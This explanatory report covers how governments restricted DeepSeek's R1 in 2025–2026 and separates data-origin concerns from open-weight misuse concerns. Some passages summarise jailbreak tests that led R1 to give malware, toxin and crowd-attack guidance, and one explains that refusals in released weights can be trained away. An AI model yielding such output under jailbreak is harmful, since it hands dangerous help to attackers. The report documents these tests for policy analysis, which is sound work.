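# Bans on Chinese AI models and the objection to releasing capable models openly

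## DeepSeek's release and the two kinds of objection

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. In January 2025 it released R1, a language model that came close to the best American systems at mathematics and science. Within weeks, governments in Europe, Asia and elsewhere began to restrict the company's products. They worried mostly that users' data went to China, where the law could oblige the company to hand it over to the government. Another objection, which is older than R1 and unrelated to China, is that anyone who publishes a capable AI model for download also gives it to people who will misuse it, for example in cyberattacks or in work on biological weapons. Both objections apply to R1, but they concern different parts of what DeepSeek released, so a rule that deals with one part may do nothing about the other.

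### What DeepSeek released, and why it startled people

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In those steps it can check its work or try another approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it. To make a first version, DeepSeek's researchers gave an existing DeepSeek model problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct final answers without showing the model how a person would reason. That version's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

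The finished R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, in mathematics and science, according to Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million to train the underlying model and $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. Estimates for training OpenAI's GPT-4 run to about $79 million. Anyone could check the prices, but the training costs were mostly DeepSeek's own figures, and the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, so the comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat suspect.

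Even with that discount, the result was awkward for the US government, which had restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had modified to comply with the restrictions (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*), and had nearly caught up anyway. On 27 January its app passed ChatGPT to top the free list in Apple's American app store (TechNode, 2025, *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store*). Christakis and Raj report that Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value the same day. Taboga warns that R1 may not account for the whole fall, because other companies were reporting earnings at the time. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call".

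The app chart probably mattered more than the share price to governments outside the United States, because a chatbot that a Chinese company ran on its own servers was suddenly on a great many phones.

### One question, three routes

People use the name "DeepSeek" for the company, its chatbot and its models, which causes much confusion. DeepSeek (2025) announced a chatbot on its website, an API and downloadable weights in a single notice on 20 January. The chatbot is also available as a phone app. An API is a programming interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get answers back. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware.

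When a civil servant uses the DeepSeek app to help word a confidential tender, her text goes to DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs and the company can read and keep what she typed. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the company's list of data it may collect, which includes prompts, uploaded files and chat history. In its privacy policy of February 2026, DeepSeek states that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China, uses people's input to train its models, and may share data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities. In the policy in force in January 2025, which BGR quoted at the time, DeepSeek also said its servers were in China. Privacy policies ordinarily allow companies to share data with authorities, but the governments that objected were concerned about which authorities could receive it.

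Now suppose she uses a writing assistant that a small Canadian firm has built on DeepSeek's API and sells. The firm's software passes her question on to DeepSeek's model, so both companies can read it. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) bars developers from using the company's name or logo without permission, so she may not know that her text goes to DeepSeek. The firm has to explain to its users how it handles their data, since DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover them. Mainland Chinese law governs the contract between the two companies.

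The third route is local deployment. Her department's technicians download the weights and run the model on the department's own machines, so the question stays there and DeepSeek receives nothing. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, another word for weights, and is too large for any laptop. DeepSeek therefore also released six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, made by training existing open models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate R1's reasoning. The smallest run on an ordinary computer.

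A department without the hardware can rent it. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, runs DeepSeek models on its own infrastructure and states that it does not store what users put in or get out. The question then goes through an American company's machines without reaching DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the Chinese company Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries, so a customer there might avoid DeepSeek's servers and still send text to a Chinese firm. Who can read the question depends on who runs the computer. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that running the model locally or with a trusted host greatly reduces the risk to data, but they expect many people to keep using the developers' own apps and APIs because it is easier.

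DeepSeek can change its hosted service (the app, the website and the API) at any time, or withdraw it from a country. It cannot change a copy of the model that someone has downloaded, but that copy still reflects DeepSeek's training, including the effects of Chinese rules on political content.

### Origin and capability

This raises two separate questions. The origin-based question is who could read the data or steer the product, and which country's law binds them. The capability-based question is what anyone who has the weights can do with them, whoever made the model and wherever it runs. A government can answer the first by examining a company's ownership, its servers and the laws that apply to it. None of that helps answer the second, which requires testing the model.

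A model can raise either question without the other. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, the larger of them called gpt-oss-120b. An Australian ministry that worries about Beijing has no such worry here, since an American company made the model and the ministry can run it on its own computers. (A government that distrusts Washington might have its own origin-based question about OpenAI and American law.) But a criminal gang can download gpt-oss-120b as easily as the ministry can. The model also scored close to R1 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from different models. It scored 1368 in December 2025, and the original R1 scored 1373, according to a table by Meinhardt and colleagues. The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer and is a poor guide to dangerous skills, but the scores give no reason to worry about what people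 can do with R1's weights while ignoring what they can do with OpenAI's.

The opposite case would be a Chinese recipe chatbot that runs on a small, mediocre model whose weights are never published. Every message goes to a server in China, so the origin-based question arises in full if officials discuss more than recipes with it. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network gains nothing from it that better models don't already offer.

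R1 raised both questions in the same week. The app and the API raised mainly the first, and the weights mainly the second.

A hosted service can also help people do harm, but its provider keeps some control. In its API terms, DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict or close accounts, keep records of suspected crimes and report them to the authorities. Someone who runs a downloaded copy doesn't need an account, so DeepSeek can't stop them by closing one.

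### What the weights hand over

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source", because the developer may keep the training data and much else private. DeepSeek described R1 as fully open-source. In practice, it published the weights, code and a technical report under the MIT License, which lets people copy, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also invited people to train other models on R1's output. Open release is permanent, because even if DeepSeek deleted the files from its own page, every copy elsewhere would still work.

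Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. R1's training is a fair example of how a developer builds them in. The researchers assembled 106,000 prompts with answers from a model, each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and trained a second model to tell the two apart. While training R1, they used this second model to score its answers and rewarded the safe ones, which made R1 less likely to give unsafe ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

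The same file of numbers stores both what R1 learned from the judge and its mathematical ability. Anyone who has the file can train the model further, which can weaken its refusals. Meinhardt and colleagues report that several investigations found the political censorship in Chinese models fairly easy to remove, and there is no obvious reason why refusals about weapons would be much harder to remove if developers instil them in the same way. A hosted service can add a separate filter that checks messages to and from the model, but someone running a private copy can leave it out.

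A harmful capability counts against publishing a model only to the extent that it adds marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and models. For example, R1's ability to write convincing phishing emails added very little risk if search engines and Llama, an older open-weight model from Meta, already gave fraudsters all the help they needed. The release added much more if R1 could guide a novice through a laboratory step that novices had never been able to complete. Any estimate of marginal risk must therefore specify the existing tools and the kind of user it assumes. The comparison also changes over time. Since January 2025, R1 has been one of the existing tools against which people must judge the next release.

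### The first restrictions and the spread of Chinese models

Governments acted quickly on the objection to DeepSeek's origin. Christakis and Raj record that Italy's data protection authority wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and two days later ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and that by 6 February regulators in Ireland, France, Luxembourg and Greece had asked questions, voiced concerns or opened investigations. Australia, Taiwan and Canada were among the countries that barred DeepSeek from government devices.

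Meanwhile, Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 such models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese total, and DeepSeek for far less. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems download the same small models repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it. But Chinese models also made up 60.5% of open-weight use among 2026 research papers that used a single family of models, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

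The most recent figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that software developers use to send text to models from many companies. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the nine most popular models that week were Chinese, up from one a year earlier. Those six accounted for 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, and two DeepSeek models alone accounted for about 80 trillion. The true Chinese share is probably higher, because the count seems to omit Chinese models further down the list.

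OpenRouter's customers are mostly people building software who care about price, and its figures leave out consumer apps, the companies' own APIs and models that organisations run for themselves. Customers also still spend nearly three-quarters of their money there on models with unpublished weights, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The 111 trillion tokens don't measure how much text reached a company in China, because several hosts often compete on the platform to serve the same model, and some have no tie to its developer.

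## Data protection authorities: Italy, South Korea and Germany

Privacy regulators were among the first European officials to act against DeepSeek. They used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which is not specific to China. It covers companies with no office in the EU if they offer a service to people there and handle their personal data. Such a company must have a legal ground for each use of the data, explain those uses, keep the data secure, and let people see, correct or delete what it holds about them. Every member state has an authority that can investigate a company, order it to stop processing data, and fine it.

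### Italy's order

Italy's authority, the Garante Privacy, wrote on 28 January 2025 to the two companies that run the chatbot, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. It published its questions the same day in a press release, *IA* (2025). The Garante asked which personal data the companies collected, where they got it, what they used it for and on what legal ground, and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model and, if they had scraped personal data from the web, how they had informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to reply.

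They replied the next day. According to the order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. In a second press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called this reply wholly insufficient.

Its staff had checked. By 30 January the app had indeed gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply. It then found these breaches:

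- DeepSeek had not cooperated with the authority, because its reply left the main questions open (Article 31).
- Its privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English (Articles 12 to 14).
- The policy did not give a legal ground for each use of personal data (Article 6).
- Without that information, people could not properly exercise their rights over their data (Chapter III).
- DeepSeek kept the data in China, contrary to the rules on security (Article 32).
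- It had not appointed a representative in the EU (Article 27).

Only the fifth ground concerns China, and the Garante gave it one sentence. It cited the privacy policy as evidence of where the data was, and made no finding about Chinese law or about how well DeepSeek protected its servers. Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* describes better evidence from that same month, when the security firm Wiz found an open DeepSeek database with over a million lines of chat histories and API secrets. Christakis also writes that the policy then in force did not state where DeepSeek stored data. If so, the fifth ground had no evidence at all. But the Garante probably read the policy correctly, since BGR quoted a passage from it about servers in China at the time.

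The order shows signs of haste. The Garante dated the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself (Christakis and Raj give the year as 2024). It also imposed a "definitive" limitation while keeping its investigation open.

The order bars the two companies from processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. It took effect when they received it, and ignoring it can lead to fines and criminal penalties. The Garante did not forbid Italians to use the chatbot and did not mention the model weights, so the order does not affect a laboratory in Italy that runs R1 on its own machines.

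The ban was still in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj, and in March Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described it as continuing. The Garante's July 2026 summary of its previous year's work, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), began with the DeepSeek decision and did not mention lifting the ban.

### The same treatment for ChatGPT

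The Garante had taken similar action against an American company, OpenAI, two years earlier. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to Christakis and Raj, its reasons were poor information for users, no valid legal ground for training on personal data, inaccurate answers, and weak age checks. The Garante gave the first two reasons again in its DeepSeek order.

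OpenAI offered to cooperate, and the Garante suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. These different responses are much of the reason OpenAI's ban lasted a few weeks while DeepSeek's has lasted well over a year.

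The Garante has continued to act against companies with no link to China. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the grounds included inadequate information for users and the late appointment of an EU representative. Both issues also arose in the DeepSeek case.

China still played some part in the order. The Garante asked about Chinese servers in its first letter, and none of the breaches for which it fined OpenAI was similar to the security ground. But if DeepSeek had kept all its data in Frankfurt and given the same answers, the Garante would still have had five grounds for its order.

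On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It based the annulment on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with an establishment in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for the whole EU. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The Garante had already opened formal proceedings and argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date. The judge disagreed and held that the Garante should have passed the whole case to Ireland.

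The judgment matters for DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. The representative it appointed in Vienna in May 2025 is only a point of contact. AI-Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?* criticises the judgment and describes how DeepSeek could use it. A dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel. If it opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before one of them issued a fine, this would defeat that fine and all the pending ones. The article doubts that the authority in the new host country could punish what DeepSeek did before it arrived, so perhaps no authority could. The Italian ban looks safer than a future fine, because the Garante imposed it when no other authority had a better claim. But the judge treated a final decision as the point when competence is fixed, and DeepSeek could argue that an urgent order issued during an investigation isn't a final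 decision.

### South Korea lets the app return

DeepSeek behaved quite differently in South Korea. It launched there on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean rules in its global launch. On 15 February, at the commission's recommendation, it took the app out of the Korean stores. People who already had the app could go on using it, as could anyone on the website, and The Korea Times (2025) reports that the commission merely advised them to be careful. (Korean government bodies separately restricted DeepSeek on their own devices, for security reasons.)

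The commission's findings, published on 24 April, were far more detailed than the Garante's. According to Christakis and Raj's summary, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without disclosing this or obtaining users' consent. It had sent the full text of prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said this served security and interface design, but the commission found no need to send the prompts. Users could not keep their prompts out of training. DeepSeek did not allow children under 14 on the service, but nothing stopped them from signing up. The privacy policy allowed DeepSeek to collect users' keystroke patterns. DeepSeek said it had drafted that passage before deciding what to collect and had never collected such data.

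DeepSeek had fixed most of this before the findings came out. It let users opt out of training on 17 March, submitted a Korean privacy policy on 28 March and stopped sending data to Volcano on 10 April. It also added an age check. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts that Volcano already held. If a company accepts such recommendations within ten days, Korean law treats them as a formal correction order (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025).

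Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. According to the newspaper, the revised policy still allowed DeepSeek to send data to three companies in China and one in the United States, but users could now refuse. The commission planned to inspect the service at least twice a year. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

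The commission could let the app back because it had objected to particular practices, and DeepSeek had changed them. Between February and April, DeepSeek was still a Chinese company under Chinese law, it still kept users' data in China, and anyone could still download R1's weights. An official who objected to Chinese ownership, or who feared what people could do with the weights, would have had no reason to let the app back.

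On 27 March, while the app was still unavailable in app stores, the commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, called the use of open-source AI models "something to be encouraged", provided that agencies watched for security problems. The Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee* (2025) reports the remark and names DeepSeek's and Meta's as leading examples of such models.

The commission had also scrutinized companies other than DeepSeek. The year before, it inspected six AI services for about five months, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. In January 2025 it sanctioned the Korean company Kakao Pay and Apple for unlawfully sending personal data abroad, as PIPC (2025) announced. In a related order, it told Alipay, a Chinese payments company, to destroy a credit-scoring model built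 on data that users had not agreed to share.

The Alipay order may help explain why DeepSeek cooperated. Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek took the Korean commission more seriously because of the commission's enforcement record, and DeepSeek had told the commission that it considered the Korean market important. DeepSeek also complied in Europe when the demand was narrow enough. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority issued an interim ruling about DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative. DeepSeek reported on 28 May that it had appointed one, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

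### Berlin and the meaning of "transfer"

Berlin's data protection commissioner objected to DeepSeek sending data to China, a problem that would be much harder to fix. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data abroad. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to review such reports but not to agree with them. Both companies kept the app in their stores. Christakis and Raj worry that such notices leave Apple and Google to judge complicated privacy disputes.

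The commissioner based the case on Chapter V of the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. A company may transfer data freely to a country that the European Commission has found to protect it adequately. China has no such finding, so DeepSeek had to provide safeguards that give people essentially the same protection as in the EU. The commissioner saw no convincing evidence that it had, given that "Chinese authorities have extensive access rights".

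Christakis argues that typing a question into DeepSeek is not a data transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. He relies on guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate. Under these guidelines, a transfer requires an organisation covered by the GDPR to pass data to another organisation outside the EU. A woman in Berlin who asks the chatbot about her rash is giving her own data directly to a company in China as a private person, so no organisation in Europe has exported it. The guidelines include almost exactly this example and conclude that Chapter V does not apply. DeepSeek must still obey the rest of the GDPR, including the security rules in Article 32, so Christakis prefers the Garante's choice of that article.

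He seems right about the typing, but what happens to the data afterwards is less clear. The Berlin commissioner wrote that DeepSeek transfers data to "Chinese data processors", and if DeepSeek hands the woman's question to another company in China, one organisation is passing data to another. The Korean commission found that DeepSeek had passed data to Volcano in this way, although its finding concerned Korean users. A German firm that builds a writing assistant on DeepSeek's API sends its customers' text to China, which is a transfer in the ordinary sense, but the firm is the exporter and has to answer for it. DeepSeek hedges in its policy, telling Europeans that they may be providing data directly or that a transfer may be taking place.

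What DeepSeek would have to do depends on whether the data flow is classed as a transfer or as direct collection. If it is a transfer, a better privacy policy won't make it lawful, because DeepSeek can't change the Chinese law that lets the state demand data. The company would probably have to keep European data out of China, which Christakis notes it has not offered to do. If the flow is direct collection, Chinese state access is still a risk that the company has to address under the security rules. Berlin's complaint therefore came closer than the others to an objection to China itself, but it concerned where the data went and who could demand it there, so an American company that sent Germans' data to servers in China would face the same complaint.

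### What privacy law leaves out

None of these authorities could have banned DeepSeek on the grounds that people might use R1 to attack a hospital or develop a toxin. According to Christakis, the security firm Kela got R1 to produce malware and detailed guidance on making toxins in January 2025, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked in ChatGPT years before. The Garante could not have based its order that month on Kela's findings, because the GDPR governs how companies handle personal data, and instructions for making a toxin contain none.

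Data protection law does cover some misuse, because it uses a victim's personal data. The Garante provisionally barred the British Virgin Islands company that operates Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, from processing personal data. It also warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that making realistic fakes of others without their consent can seriously violate those people's rights. The Garante could act against Clothoff because a company ran the service. When someone makes the same pictures with a downloaded model on a home computer, there is no operator to order to stop, and the authority would have to find that person.

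Luxembourg's data protection authority came closest to objecting to the weights. On 3 February 2025 it advised people not to install DeepSeek's model files on their IT systems. But the concern it gave was that DeepSeek might record and analyse what people typed, which applies to the chatbot, not to a copy run locally.

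## Security agencies and government devices: Australia, Taiwan, Canada and Czechia

Most of the measures called "bans on DeepSeek" are government-device bans, which require public bodies to remove a product from official devices and systems. Everyone else may keep using it. Privacy regulators had to show that DeepSeek broke a rule, but an agency that decides which software may run on government phones can exclude a product because a hostile state might exploit it, even if the company has done nothing unlawful.

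### Australia's direction

On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued Direction 001-2025, ordering government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices and to block further use. According to Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*, she wrote that they had to manage the risks from DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the data's exposure to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law".

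American companies also hand over users' data when their government lawfully demands it. Foster objected to "extrajudicial" demands, which could give a foreign intelligence service an Australian official's prompts without a judge's approval.

Foster's power came from the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules for its own bodies. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the secretary can issue a direction after considering advice from the government's technical authorities, and the head of each body must obey. Because she was managing the government's own equipment, she did not have to find that DeepSeek had broken Australian law.

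The direction binds departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government, but not government-owned companies such as Australia Post. Public servants may keep DeepSeek on personal phones that don't connect to government networks. A body can get an exemption only if it needs DeepSeek for national security or regulatory work, such as law enforcement. This is stricter than Australia's 2023 TikTok rule, which let an agency's security chief approve use for any legitimate business reason, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

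Packham (2025), in *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*, reported that government officials gave private companies that run essential services "strong encouragement" to block DeepSeek but chose not to use a law that could have compelled them. James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, replied that an app too risky for government was "hardly safe for critical infrastructure either". He had a point, since an engineer who pastes a network diagram into a chatbot may give away as much as a civil servant does. Several large companies acted anyway, including the telecoms firms Telstra, Optus and TPG.

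State governments mostly copied the federal direction. Western Australia's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) added that its position on DeepSeek "does not extend to the use of other AI products", which remained subject to the state's ordinary AI policy.

### Was the Australian ban "country-agnostic"?

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, called the government's approach "country-agnostic" and said it focused on the risk to Australia. Justin Bassi, who runs the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, disagreed. He told Packham there was good reason to worry about Chinese apps in particular, because Chinese law compels companies to share data with the intelligence services on demand.

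Burke's description fits the rule as written. Foster referred to "a foreign government" without naming China, and her reasoning would cover a company from any country whose government could issue such orders. But she could not have assessed that danger without considering which government it was. If the same app had come from a Canadian company with servers in Toronto, only her point about heavy data collection would have applied, and that point would also apply to many apps that nobody banned.

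The department's other directions also suggest that a product's country of origin matters. It restricted the Chinese-owned TikTok in April 2023. In July 2024 it told government bodies to look for signs of "Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence" when they buy and maintain technology. On 21 February 2025, seventeen days after the DeepSeek direction, Foster banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker. The reasons included foreign interference and espionage, according to GovTech Review's *Kaspersky products banned from government systems and devices* (2025). Foster presented the DeepSeek and Kaspersky directions together, as building on the 2024 series, in *Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee opening statement* (2025).

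In February 2026, the department issued a direction about weaknesses in networking systems from Cisco, an American company. Government bodies had to list their Cisco systems, install updates and check whether anyone had broken in, but they could keep the products. Cisco could repair the flaws, and the department evidently trusted it to do so, but no update from DeepSeek could change Chinese law. The department therefore had a consistent reason to treat the companies differently, and that reason depends on where they come from.

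The DeepSeek direction followed the approach officials already took to software from companies that a rival state might control, so they did not need a separate theory of AI to restrict the chatbot.

eWeek reported another reason. By its account, the department considered DeepSeek an unacceptable risk partly because the model was susceptible to jailbreak attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, for example so that it explains how to make a weapon. If Foster had relied on this, the direction would have rested partly on misuse. But the reasons that Information Age and InnovationAus quote from it are about data and foreign control. The South Australian Government repeated those reasons nearly word for word in its own ruling, which doesn't mention jailbreaks. eWeek probably mixed the department's reasons with the findings of security researchers, who were publishing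 jailbreaks of R1 at the time.

Andrew Charlton, the government's envoy for cybersecurity, gave the broadcaster ABC a longer list of worries about apps like DeepSeek, all of them about harm to users. He said the apps might expose private information, give inaccurate or politically biased answers, or lead people to malware.

### Taiwan's ban and its tests

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was much more explicit about origin. In *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, it explained the restriction with the words "Since DeepSeek AI is a Chinese product", and also cited cross-border data transfers and possible leaks. It relied on principles the cabinet had adopted in 2019 for products that endanger national cybersecurity. These cover central and local government, public schools and state-owned enterprises. Ministries must also ensure that operators of critical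 infrastructure comply, so Taiwan's restriction has a wider scope than Australia's.

Taiwanese officials were already forbidden to give confidential or personal information to any generative AI, including American ones. The ministry presumably wanted a second safeguard because that rule only works if everyone remembers it, and because an app can collect more than its user types.

So far this is the same sort of reasoning as Australia's, but Taiwan also has the clearest exception to it. The National Institute of Cyber Security, a government-backed research body, tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek's model with 500 jailbreak prompts and published the results in a short report, *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告*. The model resisted the most effective kind of attack only 20% to 32% of the time, and the least effective kind 50% to 82% of the time. Two of the report's examples are answers about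 how to attack a crowd.

The institute judged the downloadable model riskier than the online one, because it apparently came without a separate safety filter. Meta, by contrast, offered such a filter, Llama Guard, for people to download. This is a capability-based concern about weights, and it would apply equally to an American model with the same weaknesses. (The institute also warned that the Chinese government can obtain data held on servers, which is beside the point for a model that runs offline.)

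The institute advised companies not to use the model for any purpose. This protects a bank that might otherwise put a badly behaved chatbot in front of its customers, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to attack a crowd from downloading the weights. The institute expected DeepSeek's open release to inspire imitators, and gave this as a reason for companies to wait for better open models. It did not suggest that anyone should stop publishing open models.

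In March 2025 the institute's vice president, Kung Hua-chung, discussed the jailbreak tests with reporters. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the institute's position was that further restrictions would be necessary only if DeepSeek was sending Taiwanese users' personal information to ByteDance or to Tencent, another large Chinese technology company. The institute therefore did not treat the jailbreak results as grounds for a wider ban.

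In November 2025 Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, published an inspection of five Chinese chatbots. It checked the apps against 15 indicators of security violations, such as collecting screenshots or demanding access to the user's location. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Alibaba's Tongyi failed 11, Doubao and Yuanbao failed 10 each, Yiyan failed nine and DeepSeek failed eight, the fewest of the five. DeepSeek was also the only one that Taiwan had specifically barred from government devices, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025). The ban came nine months before the inspection, so it wasn't based on these results.

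The bureau also found that the models called Taiwan a province of China and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights". It found that they readily produced inflammatory or defamatory material and could, under certain circumstances, "launch remote code execution", which means running commands on someone else's computer without permission.

The second finding is hard to interpret. If a model wrote working attack code on request, that would show it could be misused, but the press accounts describe no prompt, target or result, and the phrase could also refer to a weakness in the system itself. The accounts also give no scores for American or European models, so it is impossible to tell whether the Chinese models added any marginal risk. The bureau's main concern was still that the apps send data to companies that must share it with Beijing, and it advised people to avoid downloading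 Chinese apps.

Four days after the bureau published its findings, the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, told legislators that government agencies could not use any AI application developed in China. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that she called a ban on private use "an option to be considered". Either the ministry extended the ban quickly after the inspection, or she was describing existing rules that reporters had interpreted more narrowly.

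### Canada's advice and South Korea's warning

Canada took a softer approach. On 7 February 2025 its chief information officer, Dominic Rochon, recommended that federal departments restrict the DeepSeek chatbot. Shared Services Canada, which runs the computer systems of 43 departments, then blocked it on the mobile devices under its control. Christakis and Raj quote the official reason as "serious privacy concerns" about how DeepSeek collected and kept sensitive personal information. The government called this a precaution.

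Rochon's stated reasons do not include espionage or Chinese law, and they could apply to a careless company in any country. But Rochon singled out DeepSeek in the same week as several allied governments, and its Chinese origin very likely played a part. Judged only by the published reasons, Canada's measure is closer to the Italian and Korean privacy cases than to Australia's direction.

South Korea's intelligence service also raised privacy concerns, but in more accusing terms. On 9 February it warned that DeepSeek collected too much personal data, trained its model on everything users typed and shared data with advertisers without limits. It said that, "unlike other generative AI services", DeepSeek collected typing patterns that could identify people and could send chat records to Chinese companies' servers. Several ministries had already blocked DeepSeek.

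The privacy commission later confirmed the transfers to a Chinese company, but DeepSeek denied ever collecting typing patterns. The intelligence service may have treated a clause in the privacy policy as evidence of what the app did.

Kim Myung-joo, who headed the AI safety centre at a South Korean state research institute, did raise misuse. On 17 February, just over a week after the intelligence warning, Kim told a forum that DeepSeek made it easy to find methods for making weapons of mass destruction and code for hacking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Find Weapons of Mass Destruction and Cyber Hacking Information Easily on DeepSeek*. Korean officials could have used the argument at the time, but it came from outside the bodies that were imposing restrictions.

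### The Czech warning, reason by reason

Czechia's National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) gave much fuller reasons, in 34 numbered paragraphs of its *Warning* (2025), dated 9 July. The warning covers DeepSeek's apps, website and API but exempts models that run locally without contact with the company's servers. Organisations that run critical systems must rate DeepSeek as a "High" threat in their risk assessments, meaning harm is likely or very likely, and respond with suitable measures. The government also banned the products from all state-owned devices and gave ministries 30 days to comply (NÚKIB, 2025).

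**Chinese law.** Four paragraphs argue that nobody can judge a product's security without considering the laws that bind its maker. NÚKIB cites five sets of rules:

- The National Security Law of 2015 obliges all Chinese citizens and organisations to help the authorities in matters of state security.
- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to support intelligence work and keep what they learn of it secret (Article 7).
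- The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 obliges companies to provide information on foreign clients whom the authorities suspect of spying. NÚKIB objects that the authorities define spying broadly and that no independent court reviews their decisions.
- The Company Law, as revised in 2013, requires companies to accommodate an organisation of the Communist Party (Article 19).
- Rules from 2021 require technology makers to report security flaws to a Chinese ministry within two days. The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security, and the makers may not tell foreign organisations.

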